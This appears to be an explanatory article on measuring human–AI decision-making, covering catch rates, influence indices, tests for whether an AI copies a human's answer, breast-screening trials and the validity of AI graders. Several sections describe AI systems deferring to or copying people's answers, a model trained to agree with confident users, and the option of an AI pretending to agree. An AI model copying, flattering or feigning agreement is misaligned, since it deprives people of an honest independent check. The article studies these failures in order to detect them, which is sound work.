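| AI's accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| People's accuracy alone | 70% | 70% |
| First answers that matched the AI's | 64% to 84% | 46% to 48% |
| Catch rate | 32% | 94% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 35% |
| Team's accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 98% |
| Regret | 4 points | 13 points |

(Agreement is a range because the paper does not report how often the human and the AI chose the same wrong label.)

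The complementary AI agreed with people much less often than the ordinary AI and contradicted more of their right answers, yet its team's accuracy was ten points higher. The two AIs would have scored equally in accuracy tests without people, and the ordinary one would have scored better on both agreement and regret. Of the measures in the table that describe the AI or its overlap with people, the complementary AI did better only on the catch rate and the ceiling.

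The choice of photographs probably explains part of the gain. Across the full test set, the complementary AI was less accurate than the ordinary one, with an error rate of 34% against 27%. The researchers then selected 15 photographs on which the two were equally accurate but made different errors. The right label may also be unusually easy to recognise once someone suggests it, which would help people choose well.

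The same measures work for numerical estimates if researchers use the size of each error instead of a count. In another experiment, 101 people estimated house prices with help from an AI that was off by $163,080 on average. Some also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. The photographs raised the inherent potential from $42,995 to $61,970, and the share of it that people achieved rose from 34% to 45%. The team's average error was $148,009 with photographs and $160,095 without them. People were less accurate than the AI in this experiment, so the inherent potential measures their corrections of the AI. Researchers need a separate count to credit an AI for catching the errors of a less accurate human.

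### Influence

None of these measures shows directly how much the AI's advice changed people's agreement with it. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, measure this by comparing agreement before and after the advice. Their influence index is

$$\text{influence index} = \kappa(\text{final answers, AI}) - \kappa(\text{first answers, AI})$$

where $\kappa$ stands for any measure of agreement corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. A separate measure, the AI decision impact, is the person's odds of being right with the AI divided by their odds of being right without it. A value above 1 means that the advice helped.

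In the 100-case example, again with "yes" correct half the time, the selective human's kappa with the AI rises from 0.36 to 0.68, so the influence index is 0.32. The odds of being right rise from 80:20 to 88:12, so the impact is 1.83. If the AI copies the human's answer in half the cases, the index falls to 0.16 and the impact to 1.31. But a human who always switches to the AI's answer has an influence index of 0.64, twice the selective human's, and an impact of exactly 1, which means the odds of being right don't change. The index measures how persuasive the AI is, and this persuasion may not make the human more accurate.

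Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to more than 15,000 decisions from four medical studies. Doctors assessed endoscopy videos, heart traces (ECGs), spinal X-rays and knee MRI scans before and after seeing an AI's advice.

| | Endoscopy | ECG | X-ray | MRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 81% | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| Matching answers that were wrong | 11% | 27% | 4% | 9% |
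| Answers changed after the advice | 8% | 10% | 24% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| AI decision impact | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.06 |

The X-ray and MRI studies had almost the same agreement rate, but the doctors reading X-rays changed their answers four times as often as those reading MRIs, and their odds of being right doubled. In the MRI study, most of the agreement existed before the radiologists saw the AI's advice, and they often rejected advice that would have corrected them. In the ECG study, doctors and the AI agreed on 79% of answers, and more than a quarter of those shared answers were wrong.

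The contrast between X-ray and MRI is less certain than the table suggests. The X-ray study included only 84 decisions, from seven doctors and 12 images. The overall influence index of zero for MRI is puzzling, because the paper gives figures between 0.03 and 0.18 for every subgroup of radiologists. Even so, all of these are below the X-ray figure.

The framework also includes a single score for appropriate reliance, which uses changes in confidence to include cases where the AI and doctor agreed. When they agree on a right answer, the case counts if the doctor becomes more confident. When they agree on a wrong answer, it counts if the doctor becomes less confident. This captures some information that RAIR and RSR miss, since advice can influence a doctor without changing the diagnosis. But an AI can also score highly by copying the human. In the 100-case example, an AI that repeated every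 answer would score 80% if the human became more confident each time. The four medical studies scored between 28% and 52%.

Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because odds ratios use all the cases, which should make them more precise. The gain in precision is probably small. Their measure of automation bias, for example, compares the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice with the number that they kept. RSR is calculated from the same cases, and adding hundreds of cases in which the AI was right reveals little about how people handle wrong advice.

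### Weighting errors by their cost

The counts so far give every error equal weight. Suppose that "yes" in the 100-case example means a patient has a disease, that half the patients have it, and that the human and the AI each miss ten sick patients and wrongly flag ten healthy ones. If missing a sick patient does ten units of harm and wrongly flagging a healthy one does one, the human's errors do 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 110 units of harm.

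The selective human misses six sick patients and wrongly flags six healthy ones, at a cost of 66. A more cautious human might answer "yes" whenever either party does. This human would miss only the two sick patients both parties missed, but would wrongly flag 18 healthy ones.

| | Accuracy | Final agreement with the AI | Cost of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 80% | – | 110 |
| Selective human, no copying | 88% | 84% | 66 |
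| Cautious human, no copying | 80% | 84% | 38 |
| Selective human, copying on half the cases | 84% | 92% | 88 |
| Cautious human, copying on half the cases | 80% | 92% | 74 |

The cautious human has a RAIR and an RSR of 50% each, the same as someone who tosses a coin over every disagreement, and is no more accurate than the human alone. Yet the cautious human has the lowest cost of errors in the table. If the human copies the AI instead, that cost nearly doubles, from 38 to 74, while accuracy stays at 80%. A hospital that made this switch and tracked only accuracy would not notice the increase.

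The catch rate can use the same weights, by dividing the total weight of the errors the AI catches by the total weight of all the human's errors. An AI that catches six of the ten missed patients and all ten wrongly flagged ones has an ordinary catch rate of 80%, but a weighted one of 70/110, or 64%. If it caught all ten missed patients and only six of the wrongly flagged ones, the weighted rate would be 106/110, or 96%. Lee's near-miss rate is a simpler alternative that counts high-risk cases where the AI was wrong and the final decision was right.

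*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* scores decisions by their expected payoff, which accounts for the consequences of errors. It also separates two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to recognise which cases call for following it. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024), which includes one of the framework's creators, illustrates this with data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* The teams in that study lost only a small part of their potential payoff to the first kind, so encouraging them to trust the AI more, or less, would have recovered little.

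Any such result depends on the weights. In the table's example without copying, the cautious rule is better than selective switching only if missing a sick patient is more than three times as bad as wrongly flagging a healthy one. Researchers who choose the weights after seeing the results could make either approach look better, so they should set the weights beforehand and also publish the unweighted counts.

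## How can a study detect lost independent judgement?

To detect lost independent judgement, researchers need to know what the human and the AI would each have answered without the other. That takes five records for every case:

| Record | What researchers need it for |
| --- | --- |
| Human's blind answer | Counting the human's errors and any changes after advice |
| AI's blind answer | Measuring how many of those errors the AI could catch |
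| AI's answer after seeing the human's | Measuring how many it still catches, and how often it copies |
| Final decision | Measuring the team's accuracy and the human's use of the advice |
| Ground truth | Telling corrections from new errors |

The AI needs two entries because its catch rate can change once it has seen the human's answer. If a hospital tests an AI on cases without a doctor's diagnosis, then lets doctors type their own diagnosis into the prompt, it has measured only the AI's catch rate before seeing the human's answer.

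### Testing an AI for copying

The test compares the AI with itself:

1. Collect people's blind answers to cases with known ground truth.
2. Give the AI each case in a new conversation, without the human's answer.
3. Give it the same case in another new conversation, this time with the human's answer.
4. Keep the cases on which the two blind answers differ. On the others, a match can't reveal copying.
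5. Count how often the AI moves to the human's answer.
6. Split that count by whether the human was right.

Suppose the human and the AI each answer 500 yes/no cases, each is right on 80% of them, and their errors are independent. Their blind answers differ on 160 cases, of which the human is right on 80 and the AI is right on the other 80. If the AI switches to the human's answer in half of each group, 40 cases where the human is right and 40 where the AI is right, its catch rate falls from 80% to 40% and its accuracy stays at 80%, as in the 100-case example.

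Another AI might move on 60 of the 80 cases where the human was right and on only 10 of the 80 where the human was wrong. It would move in 44% of disagreements, nearly as often as the first AI, but its catch rate would fall only to 70% and its accuracy would rise to 90%. Without the split in step 6, the two AIs would look almost the same.

The AI would change some of its answers even if it never saw the human's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the trial in which doctors used a customised GPT-4, reports that the system could give different diagnoses for the same written case. Selecting cases where the AI disagreed with the human makes this problem worse, because some of those disagreements arose by chance and would disappear if the AI answered again. A study can correct for this by running the blind condition twice. If the second blind answer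 matches the human's in 5% of the disagreements, and the answer given after seeing the human's matches in 50%, then seeing the human's answer accounts for only about 45 percentage points.

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 18.6% of its wrong answers to the physician's right one even when the prompt described the physician as wrong on all nine earlier cases. That record gave little reason to defer to the physician, so the changes may have come from ordinary variation between answers or from a second analysis of the case.

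The wording and timing of the human's answer should match real use, because an AI might resist that answer in one format and defer to it in another. Zhu and colleagues tested two formats. In the first, the model received the case and the physician's answer together, as it would from a doctor who pastes in both. In the second, the model answered first and was then told that the physician disagreed.

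Zhu and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers themselves, and for many results they averaged over all four wrong options. When doctors answer wrongly, they tend to choose plausible options, which may sway an AI more, so answers that people actually gave make a better test.

Researchers should also save exactly what the AI saw. Six of the 43 doctors in the trial's AI-second group sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in only the case, which left the AI with nothing to copy. With complete records, researchers can add the blind AI run after a study ends, if the same model version is still available.

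### Asking people before or after the advice

In a sequential design, a person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. In a concurrent design, the person sees the advice from the start and answers once. Only four of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a concurrent design, and at least two of those also used a sequential one.

Only the sequential design records the person's blind answer, and with it the errors that the AI had a chance to catch. Schoeffer and colleagues still chose the concurrent design for their framework, for two reasons. People who have committed to a first answer may stay too close to it (anchoring), and in much real work, nobody makes a decision before the AI's output appears.

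If people anchor on the answers they write down before seeing advice, the advice will look less useful than it is. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9% better on final diagnoses and next steps than doctors who had already written down their own answers. The second group may have anchored on those answers, but the AI had also been given them, so its analysis may have added less. Showing both groups an analysis produced without the doctors' answers would separate the two explanations.

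The objection about real work is harder to answer, because asking for a first answer changes the job. A doctor who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may think harder than one who only glances at the AI's answer, so doctors in the study could be more careful than they normally are at work.

A reasonable compromise is to collect blind answers on a random sample of cases and let people work as usual on the rest. If final accuracy is about the same in both sets, neither anchoring nor the extra thought is likely to have made much difference. A study can also use a comparison group without AI, but this gives only average accuracy and can't show which of a particular doctor's errors the AI caught.

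A long gap between the two answers, like the month's break in the Singapore study, weakens anchoring. It also adds noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent corrections would have happened without the AI.

### How many cases a study needs

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of human errors, not the number of cases. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, the usual formula for the number of errors is

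$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The rate isn't known in advance, so the safe choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives the largest $n$. For a margin of 10 points, $n$ = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 human errors. If the human is right 80% of the time, one case in five supplies an error, and the study needs about 480 cases. The better the human, the larger the study:

| Human's accuracy | Cases needed for 96 errors |
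| --- | --- |
| 80% | 480 |
| 90% | 960 |
| 95% | 1,920 |
| 99% | 9,600 |

Halving the margin to 5 points multiplies these figures by four.

If a study had 480 cases and the same proportions as the 100-case example, the human's and the AI's blind answers would differ on about 154 of them. That is enough to estimate how often the AI switches to the human's answer, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Splitting those cases by who was right leaves about 77 in each group and widens the margin to about 11 points.

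The fall in the catch rate is easier to measure than the rate itself, because both AI runs cover the same human errors. Suppose the AI catches 77 of 96 errors blind, then misses 8 of those 77 after seeing the human's answers. The catch rate falls by about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. So a study could detect even light copying, if the AI's answers varied little between runs.

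These figures treat every error as independent. Errors by the same doctor tend to be similar, so each one adds less information. If every doctor contributed ten errors, and the AI's success had a correlation of 0.05 between errors by the same doctor, the study would need about 45% more errors, or roughly 140 in total.

Researchers can save effort by choosing cases that people often get wrong. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, then reweighted the results to a cancer rate of 0.6%, which is closer to the rate in ordinary screening. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers, but it doesn't correct for any change in how people read the images when cancer is so common.

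### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening already collects much of this data routinely. In the typical arrangement that *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's assessment, and an experienced radiologist who can see both settles any disagreement. In the UK, however, the second reader may know the first reader's decision, as Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* explains.

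The ScreenTrustCAD trial added AI to this system as an independent reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed each mammogram without access to each other's results. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case, this time with the AI's output in view, and decided whether to recall the woman for tests. The researchers could then compare four combinations of readers on the same women:

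| Readers | Women sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

In the trial, replacing one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls, but led to 21% more discussions, based on the trial's counts. For 124 women with no second radiologist's reading, the researchers used the AI's reading instead. This guarantees that the two readings agree, but these women make up only 0.2% of the sample.

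Subtracting the first row from the last gives the figures for the 1,898 women whom only the AI flagged. The discussions led to recalls for 87 of them (5%), compared with 40% of the women flagged by at least one radiologist. Yet 22% of those 87 had cancer, compared with 15% of the other recalled women. The difference in cancer rates could be due to chance, but it fits the suspicion of Dembrower and colleagues that radiologists were inclined to dismiss a case when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong.

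A later British study had enough follow-up to test whether such dismissals missed cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the original second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it. The researchers used records covering 39 months to identify interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round. The table shows the share of these later cancers that each arrangement flagged.

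| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The AI more than doubled the number of later cancers flagged, but arbitration removed most of that gain. Overall, the final decisions caught 49.2% of cancers with the AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind answers show that arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. Researchers who kept only the final decisions would have missed this and concluded that the AI had little to add.

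The arbiters also rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, so they were not simply careless. The AI was sometimes right by luck. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases the AI had marked only the wrong place, and in 24 it had marked the cancer and nothing else. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand whether the right verdict for the wrong reason counts as a catch.

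A simulation can easily miss losses at arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI, replacing one reader with the AI raised cancer detection by 18% to 20%. Warren and colleagues used real arbiters and found a rise from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which could be due to chance. The two samples differ, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap.

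The GEMINI study in Aberdeen protected the human decision from the AI's influence more strictly. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI in the background on the mammograms of 10,889 women. Staff completed their normal double reading, including any arbitration, before seeing the AI's results. They then reviewed the 1,345 women they had not recalled but the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had already found 106 cancers.

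This design addresses much of the objection about real work, because the blind human answer is the ordinary decision. The extra work was modest, since 63% of reviews took 30 seconds or less. But the reviewers knew that their colleagues had already cleared every woman on the list, so they may have leaned towards dismissal, as in Stockholm.

### Late, biased and disputed ground truth

In ScreenTrustCAD, the two radiologists both missed 19 of the 269 known cancers, and the AI flagged all 19. The study's design guarantees this 100% catch rate, because only women flagged by at least one of the three readers could go on to a biopsy. A cancer that all three missed never entered the count. The same is true of the 11 extra cancers in Aberdeen.

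Follow-up can supply the missing cases, but it takes years and requires many women. Dembrower and colleagues planned to wait 23 months, and de Vries and colleagues need three years. The researchers planning ScreenTrustCAD assumed that 0.5% of women would have cancer and that screening would detect 70% of those cancers. Screening would then miss 1.5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a study would need about 64,000 women to collect 96 missed cancers.

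Late results can show whether a screening programme misses more cancers without measuring independent judgement. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, respectively. This is good evidence that the AI-supported programme did not miss more cancers. But the AI sorted cases instead of acting as an independent reader. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, its risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

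Ground truth can also depend on the AI under test. The Stockholm radiologists who decided which women to recall had seen its output. When they wrongly dismissed one of its flags, the woman counted as healthy unless later follow-up found the cancer. If Warren and colleagues had used the radiologists' decisions as ground truth, all 93 cancers that the AI flagged and the radiologists dismissed would have counted as false alarms. The opposite bias occurs when the people who set the ground truth defer to the AI, because its errors then count as correct. Biopsies and follow-up avoid part of this problem, but only if researchers also check some of the cases that nobody flagged.

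When no definitive test exists, experts have to judge whether an answer is correct. In the GPT-4 trial, only the final diagnosis had a correct answer set in advance. The blinded graders used their own judgement for the rest, and discussed any scores that differed by more than two points. Hiding the source of an answer prevents favouritism, but graders can still be wrong, and even a small error rate makes a catch rate surprisingly inaccurate.

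Suppose the ground truth in the 100-case example is wrong on a random 5% of cases. On average, 19 of the human's 20 real errors still count as errors, and 4 of the human's 80 right answers now count as errors too, making 23. The AI appears to catch 16 of them, so its measured catch rate is 70% instead of 80%, even though neither the human nor the AI changed any answers. Researchers can check for this by having several blinded experts judge each case and recalculating the catch rate without the cases on which those experts disagree. The remaining cases will probably be easier than average, so both rates belong in the results.

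## When is agreement worth having?

A doctor who has to treat a patient today usually can't wait to find out whether a diagnosis is correct, so a matching second opinion may be the best evidence available. Agreement may also make people more willing to listen to an AI. For some tasks, such as predicting which of two answers a reader will prefer, human judgement is the only standard.

### Matching blind answers as evidence

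In the 100-case example, the human is right in 80% of all cases. When the AI answers without seeing the human's answer and the two match, the human is right 94% of the time (64 of 68 cases). If the AI copies the human half the time, a matching answer is right 86% of the time (72 of 84). If it always copies, a matching answer is right 80% of the time, so agreement is no evidence that the human is right.

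The evidence a match provides is easier to see in odds. The human's odds of being right are 80:20, or 4 to 1. On yes/no questions with independent errors, a match multiplies those odds by the AI's own odds of being right, which are also 4 to 1. The result is 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of being right. An AI that is right half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so its agreement adds no evidence.

Real blind answers can be much weaker evidence than this. In the Geneva fracture study, the radiologists' odds of being right were about 9 to 1, or 90%. If the software's errors had been independent of theirs, a match would have raised the odds to about 35 to 1, or 97%. But the published counts imply that the shared answers were right on about 534 examinations and wrong on 48, which is 11 to 1, or 92%, barely better than the radiologists alone. A hospital that double-checked only the disagreements would have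 missed all 48 errors.

Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker method, which outperformed giving people advice, has the same weakness. It accepts any answer on which the person and the AI agree, but when the AI was wrong, people who had answered separately tended to make choices similar to the AI's.

A match is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, as with the doctors' open-ended diagnoses. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that answers equivalent forms of the same question. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than $1/L$ of the model's wrong answers, then any answer the model gives more than $1/L$ of the time must be right. If errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, $L$ is 3 and the threshold is one-third. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so $L$ is 1 and agreement cannot prove that the answer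 is right.

In the paper's tests, the errors were concentrated. On questions where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. That puts the threshold at 67% to 75% for a typical question of this kind, and higher for half of these questions.

Asking a second AI to confirm the first may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one data set, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. In another, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so agreement between two very good models may be poor protection against the mistakes they still make.

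People seem to rely on agreement even when it has no bearing on accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants could see whether an AI's conclusions from different types of input agreed. The researchers kept the AI's combined advice 75% accurate in both cases, but participants still followed it more often when the conclusions agreed.

Language models also respond strongly to how many people agree. Fang and colleagues wrote prompts in which five clinicians were split between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. Med42-8B was right on 20% of cases when one clinician supported the right diagnosis and 85% when four did. But in the prompt, the clinicians had reviewed the case independently "and then discussed their impressions", so one clinician could have persuaded most of the others.

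### Contradicting people who feel sure

An AI that often contradicts people may lose their trust, and they may then ignore it when they need it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build a model around this concern. A person whose confidence is above a threshold $\tau$ keeps their own answer. Below the threshold, they follow the AI with probability $r$:

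$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the person's} & \text{if confidence} > \tau \\ \text{the AI's with probability } r \text{, otherwise the person's} & \text{if confidence} \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The probability $r$ is $1 - d$, where $d$ is the share of the person's confident answers that the AI contradicts. Trust in the AI therefore depends only on how often it agrees with people when they feel sure, whether or not they are right.

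The team's errors then follow from the rule. Let $H_{\text{sure}}$ and $H_{\text{unsure}}$ be the errors the person would make alone on the two kinds of case, and $A_{\text{unsure}}$ the AI's errors where the person is unsure:

$$\text{team errors} = H_{\text{sure}} + A_{\text{unsure}} + d\,(H_{\text{unsure}} - A_{\text{unsure}})$$

The last term is the harm from lost trust. It grows as the AI gets better at the cases where the person is unsure, because the person then loses more by ignoring the AI.

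Suppose the human in the 100-case example is sure on 60 cases, with 4 errors, and unsure on 40, with 16 errors. Four AIs would give these results:

| AI | Confident answers it contradicts (d) | Its errors on the 40 unsure cases | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always matches the person | 0% | 16 | 80% |
| Specialises in the unsure cases | 50% | 4 | 86% |
| Compromises between the two | 20% | 8 | 86.4% |
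| Switches between the two | 0% | 4 | 92% |

A single model has trouble both matching people where they are sure and being accurate where they are not, because training it for the first can make it worse at the second. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that this trade-off can worsen without limit for a simple type of classifier. As the model approaches the best possible match with people, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy more on the cases where people are unsure, provided the two goals continue to conflict.

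Their solution is to train two models. One learns to match people's answers where people are confident, and the other learns to give correct answers where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows advice from whichever model is more confident. The matching model's confidence is its estimated chance of giving the person's answer, and the other model's is its estimated chance of being right, so the system doesn't need to know how sure the person feels about that case.

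Amin, Yin and Khanna tested this on photographs of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Source of advice | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Matching model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
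| Switching between the matching and correcting models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over standard AI and 6% over the model trained for team performance, or about 6 and 4 percentage points. The matching model made people less accurate than they were alone, presumably because its agreement with them about the objects led them to trust it too much on the dogs.

The people taking advice in this experiment were simulated, however. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from a pilot study with 500 images and 4,644 annotations, then used their reliance rule to decide when a simulated person followed the AI. The results depend on that rule, so they can't test it. Amin, Yin and Khanna do cite earlier experiments in which people judged an AI partly by whether it agreed with them when they felt confident. But when Hemmer and colleagues gave real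 people an AI that contradicted them much more often, they were ten points more accurate than with an ordinary AI. That test had only 15 photographs, which may be too few for people to lose trust in the AI.

Trust may also explain only part of the gain. The switching system was right 82.6% of the time, almost 13 points more than the standard AI, so the simulated people got better advice. The researchers had stopped training the models early, at about human-level accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. Even so, anyone who always followed the switching system would have beaten the team by 7.5 points.

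The conflict between trust and correction also shrinks as AI gets more accurate. In the 60 confident cases above, an AI that was always right would contradict the person only on their four errors. By the formula, the team would make about 5.1 errors with this AI, and 4 with an AI that was just as good on the unsure cases but never contradicted a confident answer. Pretending to agree would therefore prevent about one error in 100 cases, and only because a confident person never reconsiders in the model. If the person corrected even two of those four errors after being contradicted, the team would do better with the honest AI.

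The matching model isn't given the person's answer, but it learns to predict what people will say, so its agreement has much the same effect as copying. A person who doesn't know this may take the agreement as confirmation. Offering no advice when the person is likely to be sure would avoid both contradicting them and giving false support, but Amin, Yin and Khanna did not test this.

### Tasks with no other standard

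When an AI is judging what someone prefers, agreeing with that person is the same as being accurate. If a user likes one holiday better than another, no expert can overrule them. But the AI still has to predict the choice before seeing it. An assistant that only endorses choices the user has already made will always agree, but it can't help the user find something they would like.

Developers also use human judgement to validate AI graders, which are language models that score the work of other AI systems. They compare the grader's scores with human ratings on a sample, and if the two agree often enough, the grader scores the rest. This can save a lot of work, but a grader that agrees well with human preferences may still be unable to recognise correct answers.

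In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on two benchmarks, one made up of experts' preferences between pairs of answers and the other of pairs labelled for objective correctness.

| Grader | Agreement with human preferences | Agreement with correctness labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
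| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Range for all 21 | 79% to 85% | 65% to 96% |

These four graders look interchangeable on preferences, but two of them are wrong about correctness roughly a third of the time. (Norman and colleagues also stress that kappa on the preference benchmark is only 0.38 to 0.51. But their agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa seems to include them, so chance probably explains only part of the gap.)

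A grader can also agree with itself consistently and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so it nearly always repeated its verdict when given the same pair of answers again. Yet its choices depended heavily on which answer came first. Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from that.

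### Which mistakes a grader makes

An overall agreement rate can hide a grader that is far too generous. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a model's free-text diagnosis meant the same as one of the listed options. As a check, two resident physicians judged 70 of the same diagnoses without seeing GPT-5-mini's verdicts. Their ratings matched those verdicts 80.7% of the time (109 of 135), close to the 84.6% of items on which the physicians agreed with each other.

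By that comparison, the grader looks almost as good as a physician. But physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted (46 of 67), while they found only one valid match in 68 ratings of diagnoses it had rejected. Most of the unconfirmed matches were related diagnoses, such as an associated condition. The 80.7% agreement also depends on the sample, which had equal numbers of accepted and rejected diagnoses. With a larger share of accepted diagnoses, agreement would have been lower.

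The grader's leniency probably inflated the models' scores. Automatic text matching had already settled many answers, so only about 22 of the 72.9 percentage points that GPT-5-mini scored without advice depended on the grader. If physicians would have rejected 31% of the answers behind those points, the model's accuracy without advice falls to about 66%. The same correction lowers its score after the clinicians' misleading advice from 58.7% to about 53%, so the drop caused by the advice hardly changes. The check was small, and the grader's error rate may differ between models.

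Mistakes in one direction are even easier to miss when bad answers are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts considered about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. The models typically approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A model with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, while one that approved everything would agree on about 92.5%.

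Such a grader also makes good and bad systems look alike. If $g$ is the share of a system's feedback that is valid, the grader approves

$$0.96g + 0.75(1-g)$$

A system with 85% valid feedback gets 92.9% approval and one with 95% gets 95.0%, so a ten-point difference in validity becomes a difference of about two points in approval. Developers who know the grader's two rates from a human-labelled sample can reverse the formula to estimate $g$. Using a more elaborate version with five human-labelled data sets, Jain and colleagues estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, while individual graders were off by as much as 17.6 points.

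This correction assumes that a grader makes the same kinds of mistakes whatever it is grading. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives some reason to doubt this. It compared GPT-5.4-mini's grades with a single expert's to test whether the model could replace a human reviewer. The model scored 0.60 on solutions written by people, above the pass mark of 0.5, and zero on solutions written by AI. There were too few reviewers to settle the matter, but the result is relevant because most AI graders have to assess AI-written work.

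Adding more AI graders doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), graders from different companies made errors that were about as correlated as those of graders from the same company. Combining leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

### Human ratings that can serve as a standard

The people whose ratings validate an AI should not see its answers first. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who labelled the topics of transcripts matched an AI's labels 43.9% of the time when they had not seen its suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they had.

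In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 410 online workers labelled quotes from community discussions. Workers who saw AI suggestions readily adopted them and felt more confident, but did not work faster. When the researchers scored the AI against these workers' labels, its measured performance rose significantly.

Requiring a single rating can also distort the comparison. Someone asked whether a comment is toxic may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If people tend to settle such cases one way and an AI the other, they will appear to disagree even though each would accept the other's answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as graders of toxicity. The grader chosen by ordinary agreement performed 34% worse than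 the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. One remedy is to ask people to mark every rating they would accept.

It also helps to look separately at cases that people find clear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as a grader to classify how AI models respond when users disagree with them. For one label with four categories, the grader agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other (kappa 0.52 and 0.54), which suggests that the task was simply hard. But when both humans chose the same category, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%, so the grader could make the broad distinction but not the finer ones.

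### Conditions for informative agreement

A matching answer is informative if the two parties rarely give the same wrong answer:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{same wrong answer})}$$

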